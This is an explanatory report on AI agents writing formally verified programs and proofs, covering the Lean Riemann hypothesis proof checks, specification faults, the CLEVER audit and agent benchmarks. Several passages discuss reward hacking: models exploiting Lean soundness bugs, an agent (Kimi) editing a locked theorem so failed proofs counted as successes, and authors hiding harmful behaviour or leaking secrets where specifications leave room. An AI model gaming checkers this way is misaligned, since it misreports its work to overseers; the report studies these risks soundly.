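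Human referees have struggled with much shorter proofs. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, published by the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes the 1998 proof by Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of 12 referees said it was 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales then led a project that finished checking the proof by machine in 2014.

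The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Its formal statement was already part of Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 16 months earlier. In ordinary notation it reads:

> For every complex number s: if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

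Mathematicians already knew that the negative even numbers are zeros of ζ. ζ has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had proposed four questions for any claim of this kind. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the proof on the day it appeared. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results as of 22:05 UTC that evening:

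| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | Broken code | No errors |
| Audit the axioms of the five main theorems | Added axioms, placeholders, trust in compiled code | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical byte for byte |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Results that bypassed the kernel | All accepted |
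| Run nanoda on the exported proof | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche, another checker, on the exported proof | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Compare the five theorems with a separate challenge file | A changed statement | All five match |
| Run Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Interference from code in the source files | Still running |

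Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, the release that put check marks beside the false proof of Fermat's theorem, so successful compilation alone would have been weak evidence. Running Nanoda and Con-leche on the exported proof provides much stronger evidence. Nanoda is written in a different programming language from Lean's kernel. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof, although it is a Lean program and so depends on Lean's compiler.

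Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof, but he published the files and commands, so nobody has to rely on his log. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof and lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Sutherland's own run of that kernel was still unfinished on 22 November. Both accounts can be true if someone else's run finished sooner.

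After these checks, people still have to determine what the theorem means. The formal statement takes one line, but it depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ and the definitions beneath that. The file with only the five challenge statements contains 51,692 declarations. No kernel can confirm that a definition matches what mathematicians mean by ζ, so the communities' confidence in the statement comes from review by specialists in Lean and number theory.

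Names can be misleading too. News reports said that Alpöge had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Some mathematicians use that name for a claim about a very wide class of functions, but Sutherland specifies that the Lean theorem covers only one family, the Dirichlet L-functions. The problem is harder for software because few specifications are as short or as well studied as the Riemann hypothesis.

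*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, observed that no human yet fully understood the proof. A water company installing a verified firewall mainly needs the theorem about it to be true, though a mathematician may well want to understand the proof too.

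### Whether agents can game the checker

Developers train many AI models by rewarding success at tasks, but a model may learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. ARIA rightly argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, but a model could still look for a bug in the checker or exploit a specification that is too weak.

The Lean exploits of 2026 show that current models can help find soundness bugs, but they don't show a model cheating on its own initiative. Hulin and Trail of Bits used AI to look for faults, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes Kumar's disproof as a knowing use of the bug, which reviewers could find. The post also mentions soundness bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers, and says it is unclear whether OpenAI searched for all of them or found some through reward hacking.

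Its two authors, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof of a significant result will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass `comparator` and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max bets that it will happen, because AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean and such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating. But he thinks experts would notice, because any attack on the kernel must be present in the exported file, which they can examine with their own tools. For example, the Collatz proof's invalid definition immediately produces an error when written as ordinary Lean code. He still worries about exploits hidden in very large proofs. Running several up-to-date kernels on every export would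 reduce that risk, and the con-leche run suggests that an extra check can take only minutes even for 17 million lines.

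## Writing down what the system should do

A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement. No program can check a specification this way, because a specification has to match an intention, which exists only in people's heads. Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

When a kernel checks every proof, most of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the assumptions. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and had AI systems write some of the proofs, but people still had to design the specifications. The seL4 team spent years working with their specification, which gave them many chances to notice mistakes. If an agent writes the proof, people lose most of those chances.

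### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works. A natural first specification is that the output is in order:

> For all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order. So does a function that always returns 1, 2, 3. The user could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. This excludes both functions, but it still allows one that drops repeats and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The condition has to count:

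> For every number x, x occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

Together, the two conditions fully determine the output. The smallest number must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

A program can meet both conditions and be useless or harmful. It could try every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. The program could use up the machine's memory or write a copy of the list to a public file. Its running time could depend on the numbers, so that anyone who measures the time learns something about them. To exclude such programs, the user needs further conditions and a model that represents time, memory and communication.

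### Four faults

Specifications can be faulty in four main ways:

| Fault | Effect | Example for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | The assumptions can never hold, so every program satisfies the specification | "If the list has fewer than zero elements, the output is in order" |
| Too weak | Some wrong programs satisfy it | "The output is in order" |
| Contradictory | No program satisfies it | "Each number occurs as often as in the input, and the output has no repeats" |
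| Faithful to the text but not to the intent | It matches the request as written, but not what the user wanted | "Smallest first", when the user wanted the largest first |

People usually notice a contradictory specification because they cannot prove that any program satisfies it. Vacuous and weak specifications are more dangerous because they make proofs easier. A tool can detect a vacuous specification by checking whether any input meets its assumptions, and a weak one by checking whether deliberately incorrect programs satisfy it.

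Neither check helps if the specification doesn't describe what the user wants. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4), while another may want to remove every number that occurs more than once (1, 3, 4). An agent can write a precise specification for either reading and prove a program correct against it, but the request doesn't determine which one the user meant.

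### Scoring a specification

Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". To close it, he proposes "intent formalization", in which AI translates an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. These need not be complete. Tests take the least effort, and each gives the right output for one input. Next come conditions that the program checks every time it runs, and then conditions that a verifier proves for all inputs. Last are specialised languages in which a specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. Users can choose how much to specify, depending on how reliable the program has to be.

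To judge a specification before anyone has written the program, Lahiri uses tests and two measures. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct output in every test. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. For the sorting function, suppose the test input is 3, 1, 3:

| Output | "In order" | "In order, same numbers" | "In order, same counts" |
|---|---|---|---|
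| 1, 3, 3 (correct) | passes | passes | passes |
| empty list | passes | fails | fails |
| 1, 3 | passes | passes | fails |
| 3, 1, 3 | fails | fails | fails |
| 1, 3, 4 | passes | fails | fails |
| Completeness | 25% | 75% | 100% |

All three specifications are sound on this test and differ only in completeness. The score depends on the choice of alterations. Without the output 1, 3, the specification that ignores counts would also score 100 per cent. As Lahiri notes, the alterations should therefore resemble mistakes that people and AI models make. Someone also has to supply correct outputs for the tests, and these outputs may reflect the same misunderstanding as the specification.

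Even so, such scores can reveal faults that experts miss. For a function that returns the common elements of two lists, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification that required every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", although an empty list always satisfies it. The fix is to require that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. Across the full set of specifications, the automated measures revealed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the reviewers had missed.

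### The CLEVER audit

A 2026 audit found flaws in half the specifications in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the description, without seeing the reference, and prove the two equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all of these steps for more than one problem.

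Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the benchmark to three agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. If an agent found that the two specifications were not equivalent, it had to say whether one was wrong or both were defensible readings of the English, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample.

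Claude Code ran with three different sets of instructions. Counting its best result for each problem, it wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8 per cent) but proved equivalence with the reference for only 67 (41.6 per cent). The agent itself judged validity by comparing its specification with the reference and deciding whether its own was an acceptable reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements, but nobody else confirmed them, so the 98.8 per cent is less certain than the count of proofs.

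The evidence about the references is stronger. Sosso and colleagues sent all their findings to CLEVER's creators, who agreed that 80 of the 161 references were flawed. In another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the English allowed another reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference.

Some of the flaws would be serious in real software. One specification for a cipher described decryption instead of encryption. Another accepted a program that answers "YES" to every question. A third lacked the sorting example's condition about counts, so a program that drops repeats could pass.

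Misreadings of the English account for 21 of the flawed references, but 48 contain mistakes in the use of Lean. In 15 of these, the author wrote "and" where "if … then" was needed. When the divisor is zero, no program can satisfy "the divisor is positive and the result is correct", whereas every program satisfies "if the divisor is positive, the result is correct". In 12 others, the author left out brackets. Lean reads "A and B implies C" as "(A and B) implies C". If the author meant A, "the output has the right length", as a separate requirement, a program can satisfy the whole statement by returning an output of the wrong length, because "A and B" is then false.

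Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the others, and these proofs are valid but establish the wrong property. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems where the flaw weakened the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64.

Comparison with a reference can also succeed for a bad reason. CLEVER treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if this holds:

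> For every program f: f satisfies P on all inputs if and only if f satisfies Q on all inputs.

If both specifications are self-contradictory, no program satisfies either, so the equivalence is true even when P and Q are unrelated. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

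Even a sound reference fixes only one reading of an ambiguous text. The researchers asked Claude to write out every admissible reading of the 105 problems on which one of its earlier runs had not matched the reference. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced matched. One problem asks for a program that returns a zero of a polynomial as a fraction. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact zero, but x³ + 2 is not zero for any fraction, so no program could satisfy them. The reference allowed an approximation, which the English problem statement did not mention.

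The audit also supports the advice to fix a theorem's statement before giving it to an agent. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was not allowed to change, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some failed attempts counted as successes until the researchers added a check that restored the original text.

Every problem in CLEVER is a single function, and larger systems give authors more opportunities for mistakes. But the agents were good at finding the flaws. In 81 problems, the reference or one of its helper definitions was faulty, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts did not contribute to the final list, between them identified the reference as the problem in 77. Agents could therefore both write proofs and review specifications, provided that people settle the ambiguities.

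### KRACK, an attack that broke no theorem

A specification can be correct for each part of a system and still miss a fault in how the parts work together. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the network's access point, in a "handshake" that gives them a fresh key. They then encrypt each packet of data with the key and a packet number, which starts at zero and goes up by one with each packet.

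Researchers had proved theorems about both the handshake and the encryption, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). A 2005 paper proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker replays messages or tampers with them. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

The handshake was 14 years old when Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to attack it. The attack, known as KRACK, works as follows:

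1. The access point sends the third message. The device installs the key, sets its packet number to zero and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply.
3. The access point receives no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets its packet number to zero. It then encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

The key and the packet number determine a stream of bits k, which the device combines with the plain text p using "exclusive or", written ⊕. Two packets with the same number therefore become c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k. Combining c₁ and c₂ the same way cancels k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂. An attacker who can guess p₁ can then compute p₂ without the key.

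Both theorems remain true. The key is still secret, as the handshake theorem claims, and the encryption theorem applies only if packet numbers do not repeat. Nobody had proved that the handshake prevents repeats, and Green found no sign that anyone had closely examined the handshake and the encryption together. The standard also had no formal description of the states a device passes through, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode. On Android 6, the repeated message made devices install an all-zero key.

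*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, presents the first model detailed enough to reveal KRACK. The model includes the handshake, the encryption and their interactions, which researchers had to extract from a standard of more than 3,000 pages. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by Galois, a company that does verification research for clients, warns that researchers are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" when their theorem covers much less. Readers may then stop looking for faults in the parts the theorem doesn't cover.

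### Specifications that take little writing

People can often avoid describing everything a program should do. One way is to prove a property that almost any program should have, such as never crashing or never reading memory outside its own data. In Klaus and colleagues' translation into Lean, each function either returns a value, fails or runs forever, and an arithmetic overflow counts as a failure. Proving that a function cannot fail shows that it never crashes. This proof doesn't require anyone to define the right answer, so even a program that always returns zero would pass.

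Another way is to prove that a new program gives the same result as one people already trust:

> For every input x: new(x) = old(x).

A specification can require a program to behave the same way as a trusted reference, such as an older version of the program. This suits a program that someone has rewritten to run faster or in a safer language, but the specification carries over every fault in the old version, including any that the rewrite was meant to remove. The trusted reference can also be a mathematical definition. Klaus and colleagues proved that a step in a widely used cryptographic toolkit agrees with the definition in a public Lean library, which other people can inspect and reuse.

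Published standards offer a third source. 3DGen, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, uses AI agents to translate the English text of internet standards into a formal language for data formats. A verified tool then generates a parser, a program that reads data in that format. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including the one for looking up internet addresses. The proof covers only the step from the formal description to the parser. 3DGen uses generated tests to check whether the description matches the English. The standard itself can also be ambiguous or unsafe, as KRACK demonstrated.

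### Whether most software can have a specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for most software, however much they spend. It contrasts web browsers, which nobody can define formally, with the C compiler GCC. People know how to build a verified GCC because they can state what a compiler should do, although building it would be absurdly expensive.

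According to Galois, a useful specification is mathematically simple and easy to reason about. It describes a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, designers and users agree on it, and it changes little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and they are the main successes of formal verification. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects people to verify all such systems quickly and then struggle to verify others.

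Its main example is PDF, a document format with a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Developers have an incentive to make these programs open as many files as possible, since users blame the program when a document fails to open. Each program therefore repairs faulty files in its own way, and two programs may interpret the same file differently. Galois worked on a formal specification for several years with the association that maintains the standard. The specification matched neither what existing programs do nor any agreed view of what they should do. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as either good or bad.

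Galois also describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they had never thought about it. AI may help here, because people often find it easier to judge an example than a formula. TiCoder, another system Lahiri worked on, generates several programs from one request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. The user then checks a proposed output for one of these inputs. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, for example, the user might be asked whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly assessed rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder.

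The study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri acknowledges that the method needs a lot of computation for large programs, because it has to sample many plausible versions to find where they differ. It also relies on a user who can recognise the right answer. Examples would show where makers of PDF readers disagree, but someone would still have to settle the disagreements. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to help when knowledge is spread across several parties, which is closer to this problem, though a tool cannot give anyone the authority to decide.

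Galois's objection applies mainly to complete specifications. Galois accepts that the core functions of most systems follow some formal specification. A browser can also be free of memory errors even if nobody can specify everything it should do. The kind of firewall ARIA has in mind should be easier to specify than a browser or PDF, since it mostly parses messages and applies rules to them. The objection is more serious for the idea that people could accept AI-written software in general without reading it.

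### What an author can hide

An author who wants a program to misbehave can include any unwanted behaviour that the specification doesn't rule out. The proof would still be valid, so a proof checker would accept it.

One such place is outside the specification's assumptions. Suppose a specification covers only how a program handles well-formed messages. The program's author could make the program switch off its security log when it receives a malformed message containing a particular pattern. Ordinary tests would almost never include that pattern, but an accomplice could send it at any time.

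A specification that permits more than one output can also let a program's author leak secrets. For example, a specification for sorting people by age may leave open the order of two people of the same age. The author could use each such pair to leak one bit of a secret, by putting one person first for a zero and the other first for a one. The author could also leak secrets through effects that the formal model leaves out, such as running time.

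The recipient can reduce this freedom, first by writing or choosing the specification instead of accepting the author's, as in proof-carrying code. The specification should define the response to every input, including malformed ones, and allow only one output where a choice serves no purpose. It should also list everything the program may read, change or contact, and require a proof that the program touches nothing else. Running the program in an environment that blocks all other access helps where the formal model is incomplete.

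A second agent could also search for programs that satisfy the specification but do harm. This is Lahiri's completeness test with deliberately harmful programs instead of natural mistakes. Each program the agent finds points to a missing condition, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

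## How AI agents write programs and proofs

Once someone has fixed a specification, an agent has to write a program that satisfies it and a proof that the checker accepts. The agent reads the specification and the surrounding definitions, writes some code, proposes the invariants and lemmas it expects to need, and runs the checker. If the checker rejects the attempt, the agent reads the error, repairs the code or the proof, and tries again. When a goal is too hard to prove in one piece, the agent splits it into smaller lemmas.

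### Adding up the numbers from 1 to n

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The specification assumes n ≥ 0 and requires the result s to equal n(n+1)/2. Working in a language like Dafny, the agent writes this program:

> Set i = 0 and s = 0. While i < n, add 1 to i and then add i to s.

The solver needs a loop invariant, and the agent proposes s = i(i+1)/2. The tool then checks three claims:

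1. The invariant holds at the start, because 0 = (0 × 1)/2.
2. Each pass preserves it. A pass adds i+1 to s, and i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is the same formula for the new i.
3. When the loop ends, s = n(n+1)/2. The loop ends once i < n is false, so the solver knows that i ≥ n and s = i(i+1)/2. The claim does not follow from these two facts, and the tool rejects it.

The program is correct, since i goes up by one on each pass and stops exactly at n. But the solver's only information about earlier passes is the invariant, so it can't rule out the loop ending with n = 3, i = 5 and s = 15, when the right answer is 6.

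The agent reads the error, notices that the invariant doesn't include i ≤ n, and adds it. This condition holds at the start because n ≥ 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because a pass begins only if i < n, so i+1 ≤ n. At the end, i ≥ n and i ≤ n together give i = n, which completes the proof.

The specification never mentions i, so the agent had to come up with the missing condition itself. Larger proofs often fail because the agent doesn't find such a condition. An agent could also remove the error by deleting the requirement on s, which is why developers usually lock the specification. Or it could replace the loop with the formula n(n+1)/2, which is legitimate and leaves almost nothing to prove.

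### From predicting steps to general coding agents

Early systems learned from human proofs to predict the next tactic, and a search procedure tried out the predictions. One of them, ASTactic (2019), proved 12.2 per cent of about 13,000 theorems from Coq projects. Large language models made it possible to write a whole proof at once, as Baldur did for Isabelle in 2023. Baldur also used error messages to repair failed proofs. Later systems for Coq added backtracking, rules for splitting goals and searches for useful lemmas. According to Kan and colleagues, the main ones each proved between a third and a half of the theorems they were tested on.

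People designed the proof procedure in all these systems, but in July 2026 Kan and colleagues tried leaving it to the model. Their system, Aria, gives one lemma at a time to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. When Coq rejects an attempt, Aria returns the line that failed, the error message and the goal still open. If the agent is proving "P and Q implies Q and P" and offers its proof of P where it needs Q, the report identifies that step and shows that Q remains to be proved. The agent can retry up to 30 times in the same conversation, which includes its earlier attempts. Aria also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, and rejects placeholders, new axioms and changes to the lemma.

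The main test used Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Kan's team deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas. The agent proved them all again in about 380 hours of model time, 79 per cent at the first attempt. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard library, including its locks, and all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, of which an earlier AI prover had proved only about one in eight.

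Kan and colleagues conclude that special scaffolding is unnecessary and even limits what a model can do. Aria did better than the specialised systems, but it was compared with their published scores, which came from older models. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, may therefore come from Opus 4.7. The experts who wrote Iris also helped the agent by deciding which lemmas to prove and in what order. This matters because the agent did better when the material was divided into smaller lemmas. For three files of Iris, the Lean version has 72 lemmas and the Coq version has 49. The agent proved 90 per cent of the smaller Lean lemmas at the first attempt, against 76 per cent of the Coq ones.

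### Vericoding, from 27 to 95 per cent

The vericoding benchmark of 2025 has more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For each problem, a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. Lean was the hardest of the three languages, with a pass rate of 27 per cent at release.

In May 2026 Yao returned to 423 of the Lean problems, which he chose for the quality of their specifications. They cover arithmetic on very large numbers, data structures and memory safety.

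| Model | Set-up | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original, 2025 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Original, five attempts | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent loop, 10 model calls | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent loop, 50 model calls | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agent loop, 50 model calls | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | First tree search, 50 model calls | 67.8% |

In the original set-up, the model was given its last failed attempt and the error, but nothing earlier. It had no tools, and Yao ran it without reasoning. In the agent loop, the model reasons before answering, keeps the whole conversation and can search Lean's mathematical library. Switching to the newer model in the original set-up raised the score by only two percentage points, and adding the loop raised it by another 70. Yao changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from his results which mattered most. GPT-5.4-mini's score shows that a good loop does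 not make up for a weaker model.

Yao also tested whether agents do better when they use a search procedure. An agent may get stuck on a bad plan it chose early. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-5.4 solved 20 of 62 within 20 calls and another 22 in the next ten, which might mean that it often changed its plan late. In Yao's first tree search, a parent agent sends out several subagents with different advice and gives each up to five turns. It can then adopt a partial proof from one of them and send out more subagents from there.

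With the same 50 calls, this search solved far fewer problems than the plain loop. A second version continues from a subagent's entire conversation, not just its partial proof. It solved more of the moderately hard problems with fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), but the plain loop still solved more of the hardest ones. Yao attributes this to uninterrupted work.

### Vero: whole projects

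Scores have reached 95 per cent, so these problems can no longer distinguish between the best agents. Most also involve a single function, whereas real software consists of many functions that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), published in August, introduces a harder test of 43 Lean projects, each with several modules. Thirty come from Python libraries and 13 from verified projects in Dafny, Verus and Coq. The 43 projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total.

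Vero has two modes. In "proof-only" mode, the agent receives a working program and has to prove that it meets every specification. In "code-and-proof" mode, the agent also has to write the functions. The agent has 90 minutes per project, and a project counts as solved only if it proves every specification.

| Agent | Solved, code and proof | Solved, proof only | Specifications proved, code and proof | Cost, code and proof |
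|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87% | $2,865 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 60% | $1,983 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65% | $928 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47% | $633 |

The costs cover all 43 projects and are partly estimates, because many runs reached the time limit before their spending was reported. The limit also affected the scores, because Opus and Sonnet were often still writing proofs when time ran out. They never attempted about 78 per cent of the specifications they missed.

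The best agent proved 87 per cent of the specifications but finished only 63 per cent of the projects. Ye and colleagues infer that agents are good enough at individual proofs and that their main weakness is organising a whole repository. An agent has to find the facts that many specifications depend on, prove each one once as a reusable lemma, and keep all the files consistent.

The successful runs support this. In 80 of the 82, at least two specifications shared a lemma that the agent had written, and in 65 at least five did. Typically more than 70 per cent of the lines of proof were in such helper lemmas. One project is a contract that stores deposits in a tree. One of its specifications requires that adding a batch of deposits give the same result as adding them one at a time. A proof that reasons from each deposit to the next also needs the contract to be in a valid state after each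 one, which the specification doesn't guarantee. GPT-5.5 therefore proved a stronger statement, which adds that the state remains valid and the tree keeps its height. This is the same kind of repair as adding i ≤ n to the summation loop. For the whole project, the agent wrote 99 helper theorems and about 6,000 lines.

The failures were also concentrated in one kind of specification. In another contract project, all eight runs (four agents in two modes) proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 are about a single call, for example that only the owner can empty the account. The six are about every state the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires an invariant that holds across all sequences of calls, which no agent found.

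The agents mostly lacked the ability to find the few general facts that a group of specifications depends on. "Organisation" here does not mean keeping track of many files, since specifications that referred to other modules were barely harder than the rest. Agents failed more often when a specification called the same function repeatedly or relied on definitions that the project supplied. Finding a good invariant is itself a proof skill, so the line between local skill and organisation is less clear than Ye and colleagues suggest.

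They also rarely reconsidered their own code. In a project on polynomials, Opus wrote a function whose definition differed slightly from that of a reference function, and then had to prove that the two always agree. It tried to prove this in 16 separate files. Copying the reference definition would have made the proof trivial.

Agents sometimes proved more when they could choose the code. One project requires a program that finds the lowest-cost way to assign workers to jobs. The reference program is a 409-line implementation of the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but intricate, and each agent that had to verify it proved 12 of the 19 specifications. In code-and-proof mode, three of the four agents wrote a simpler program that tries every possible assignment, and they proved all 19. This program satisfies the specifications because they don't limit running time, but it would be far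 too slow for 20 workers.

### Choosing where to spend effort

In October, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argued for putting more structure back into agents in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*. Most goals in a software proof are routine, but a few are hard and hold up the rest. An agent that treats them all the same wastes money on the easy ones.

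CoCo-Prover keeps a graph of open goals and the dependencies between lemmas. An AI agent called the router examines the goals that are ready to work on and chooses among four tools. One applies Lean's automatic tactics without calling a model. Another writes a proof within a limited budget. A third proposes a helper lemma that several goals could share. The fourth diagnoses why an attempt failed, looks for a counterexample, and can return to an earlier point without discarding work that is still valid.

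The team tested only proofs, using three models and giving CoCo-Prover and its rivals the same spending limits. On Vero, CoCo-Prover solved 23 projects with GPT-5.6-Terra, 26 with Gemini-3.5-Flash and six with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model developers' own coding agents solved one, three and none, respectively, with the same models. The advantage was much smaller on single functions, because a competing system, Humanize, solved nearly everything on two of the three benchmarks. There CoCo-Prover mainly saved money. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it spent 31 per cent less than Humanize on the CLEVER problems that both solved.

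These results seem to contradict Kan's finding that scaffolding is unnecessary. One explanation is that Aria received lemmas that experts had already chosen, whereas an agent working on Vero has to invent them. Without its lemma planner, CoCo-Prover solved three fewer problems in a small test of 30 single-function problems and cost 42 per cent more. But a plain coding agent can also do well on Vero. Codex with GPT-5.5 at its highest effort solved 25 projects in the original proof-only test, at an average cost of about $69 per project. The two tests used different models and limits, so their scores can't be compared directly, but they suggest that scaffolding helps most when the model is weaker or the budget is tight.

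### Making a program faster without changing what it does

Programs that are easy to prove correct are often slow, such as one that tries every possible assignment. An agent can keep the slow program as a reference, write a faster version and prove that the two always give the same result. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) calls this verified optimization. The slow program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate specification for the faster version.

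One example finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the largest selection of numbers that increase and stay in their original order. In 3, 1, 2, 5, the answer is 1, 2, 5. The old program tries both taking and skipping each number, so it explores about a billion branches on an increasing list of 30 numbers.

The agent's version starts from the end of the list and records, for each number, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there. For 3, 1, 2, 5, it records 1 for the 5, then 2 for the 2, 3 for the 1 and 2 for the 3. Computing each entry only requires checking the later ones, so 30 numbers take fewer than 500 lookups. The researchers found that the new version was more than 4,000 times faster.

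The proof was the hard part because the old program keeps track of the last number it took, while the table is organised by position. The agent connected them with a lemma that, for every remaining part of the list and every possible last number, looking up the answer in the table gives the same result as the old recursion. The agent could then prove the two programs equal by working through the list one number at a time.

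The researchers used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to produce faster, proved versions of 156 out of 189 short Lean functions. The median speedup over all 189 was only 12 per cent, but speedups ranged up to 128,000 times. The three largest came from replacing a loop that sums numbers with a formula, much like returning n(n+1)/2 in the summation example.

The team also had agents speed up whole applications. Few applications exist in Lean, so agents first translated programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. In 17 of these translations, agents then produced 92 faster functions, with proofs that they were equivalent to the originals. Of 51 typical uses of the applications, 47 became faster, and the average speedup across all 51 was 12 per cent. The average speedup of the functions was 86 per cent, but they account for only part of an application's running time.

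The optimised Lean applications are not yet an improvement for people who use the original programs, because they ran at about 15 per cent of the originals' speed on average and were faster in only three of the 51 uses. There is also no proof that the translations behave like the original programs. The researchers checked this with tests, and across the 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 88 per cent of the tests that the originals passed. The proofs do not cover file and network access, and they assume that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. For Rust, it may be safer to translate the old and new versions into Lean only for the proof, and then run the new Rust version.

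### How far to trust the scores

After the CLEVER audit, faulty specifications are a serious concern for any benchmark of this kind. While building Vero, its developers let agents submit proofs that a specification was false or impossible to satisfy. The developers found and repaired 38 faulty specifications in nine projects. For example, one specification required a function to recognise the character "=" as padding, while another required the function to reject it. Vero's evaluation used the repaired benchmark. This method cannot find specifications that are too weak, because they are still true, so Vero relies on human review to catch them.

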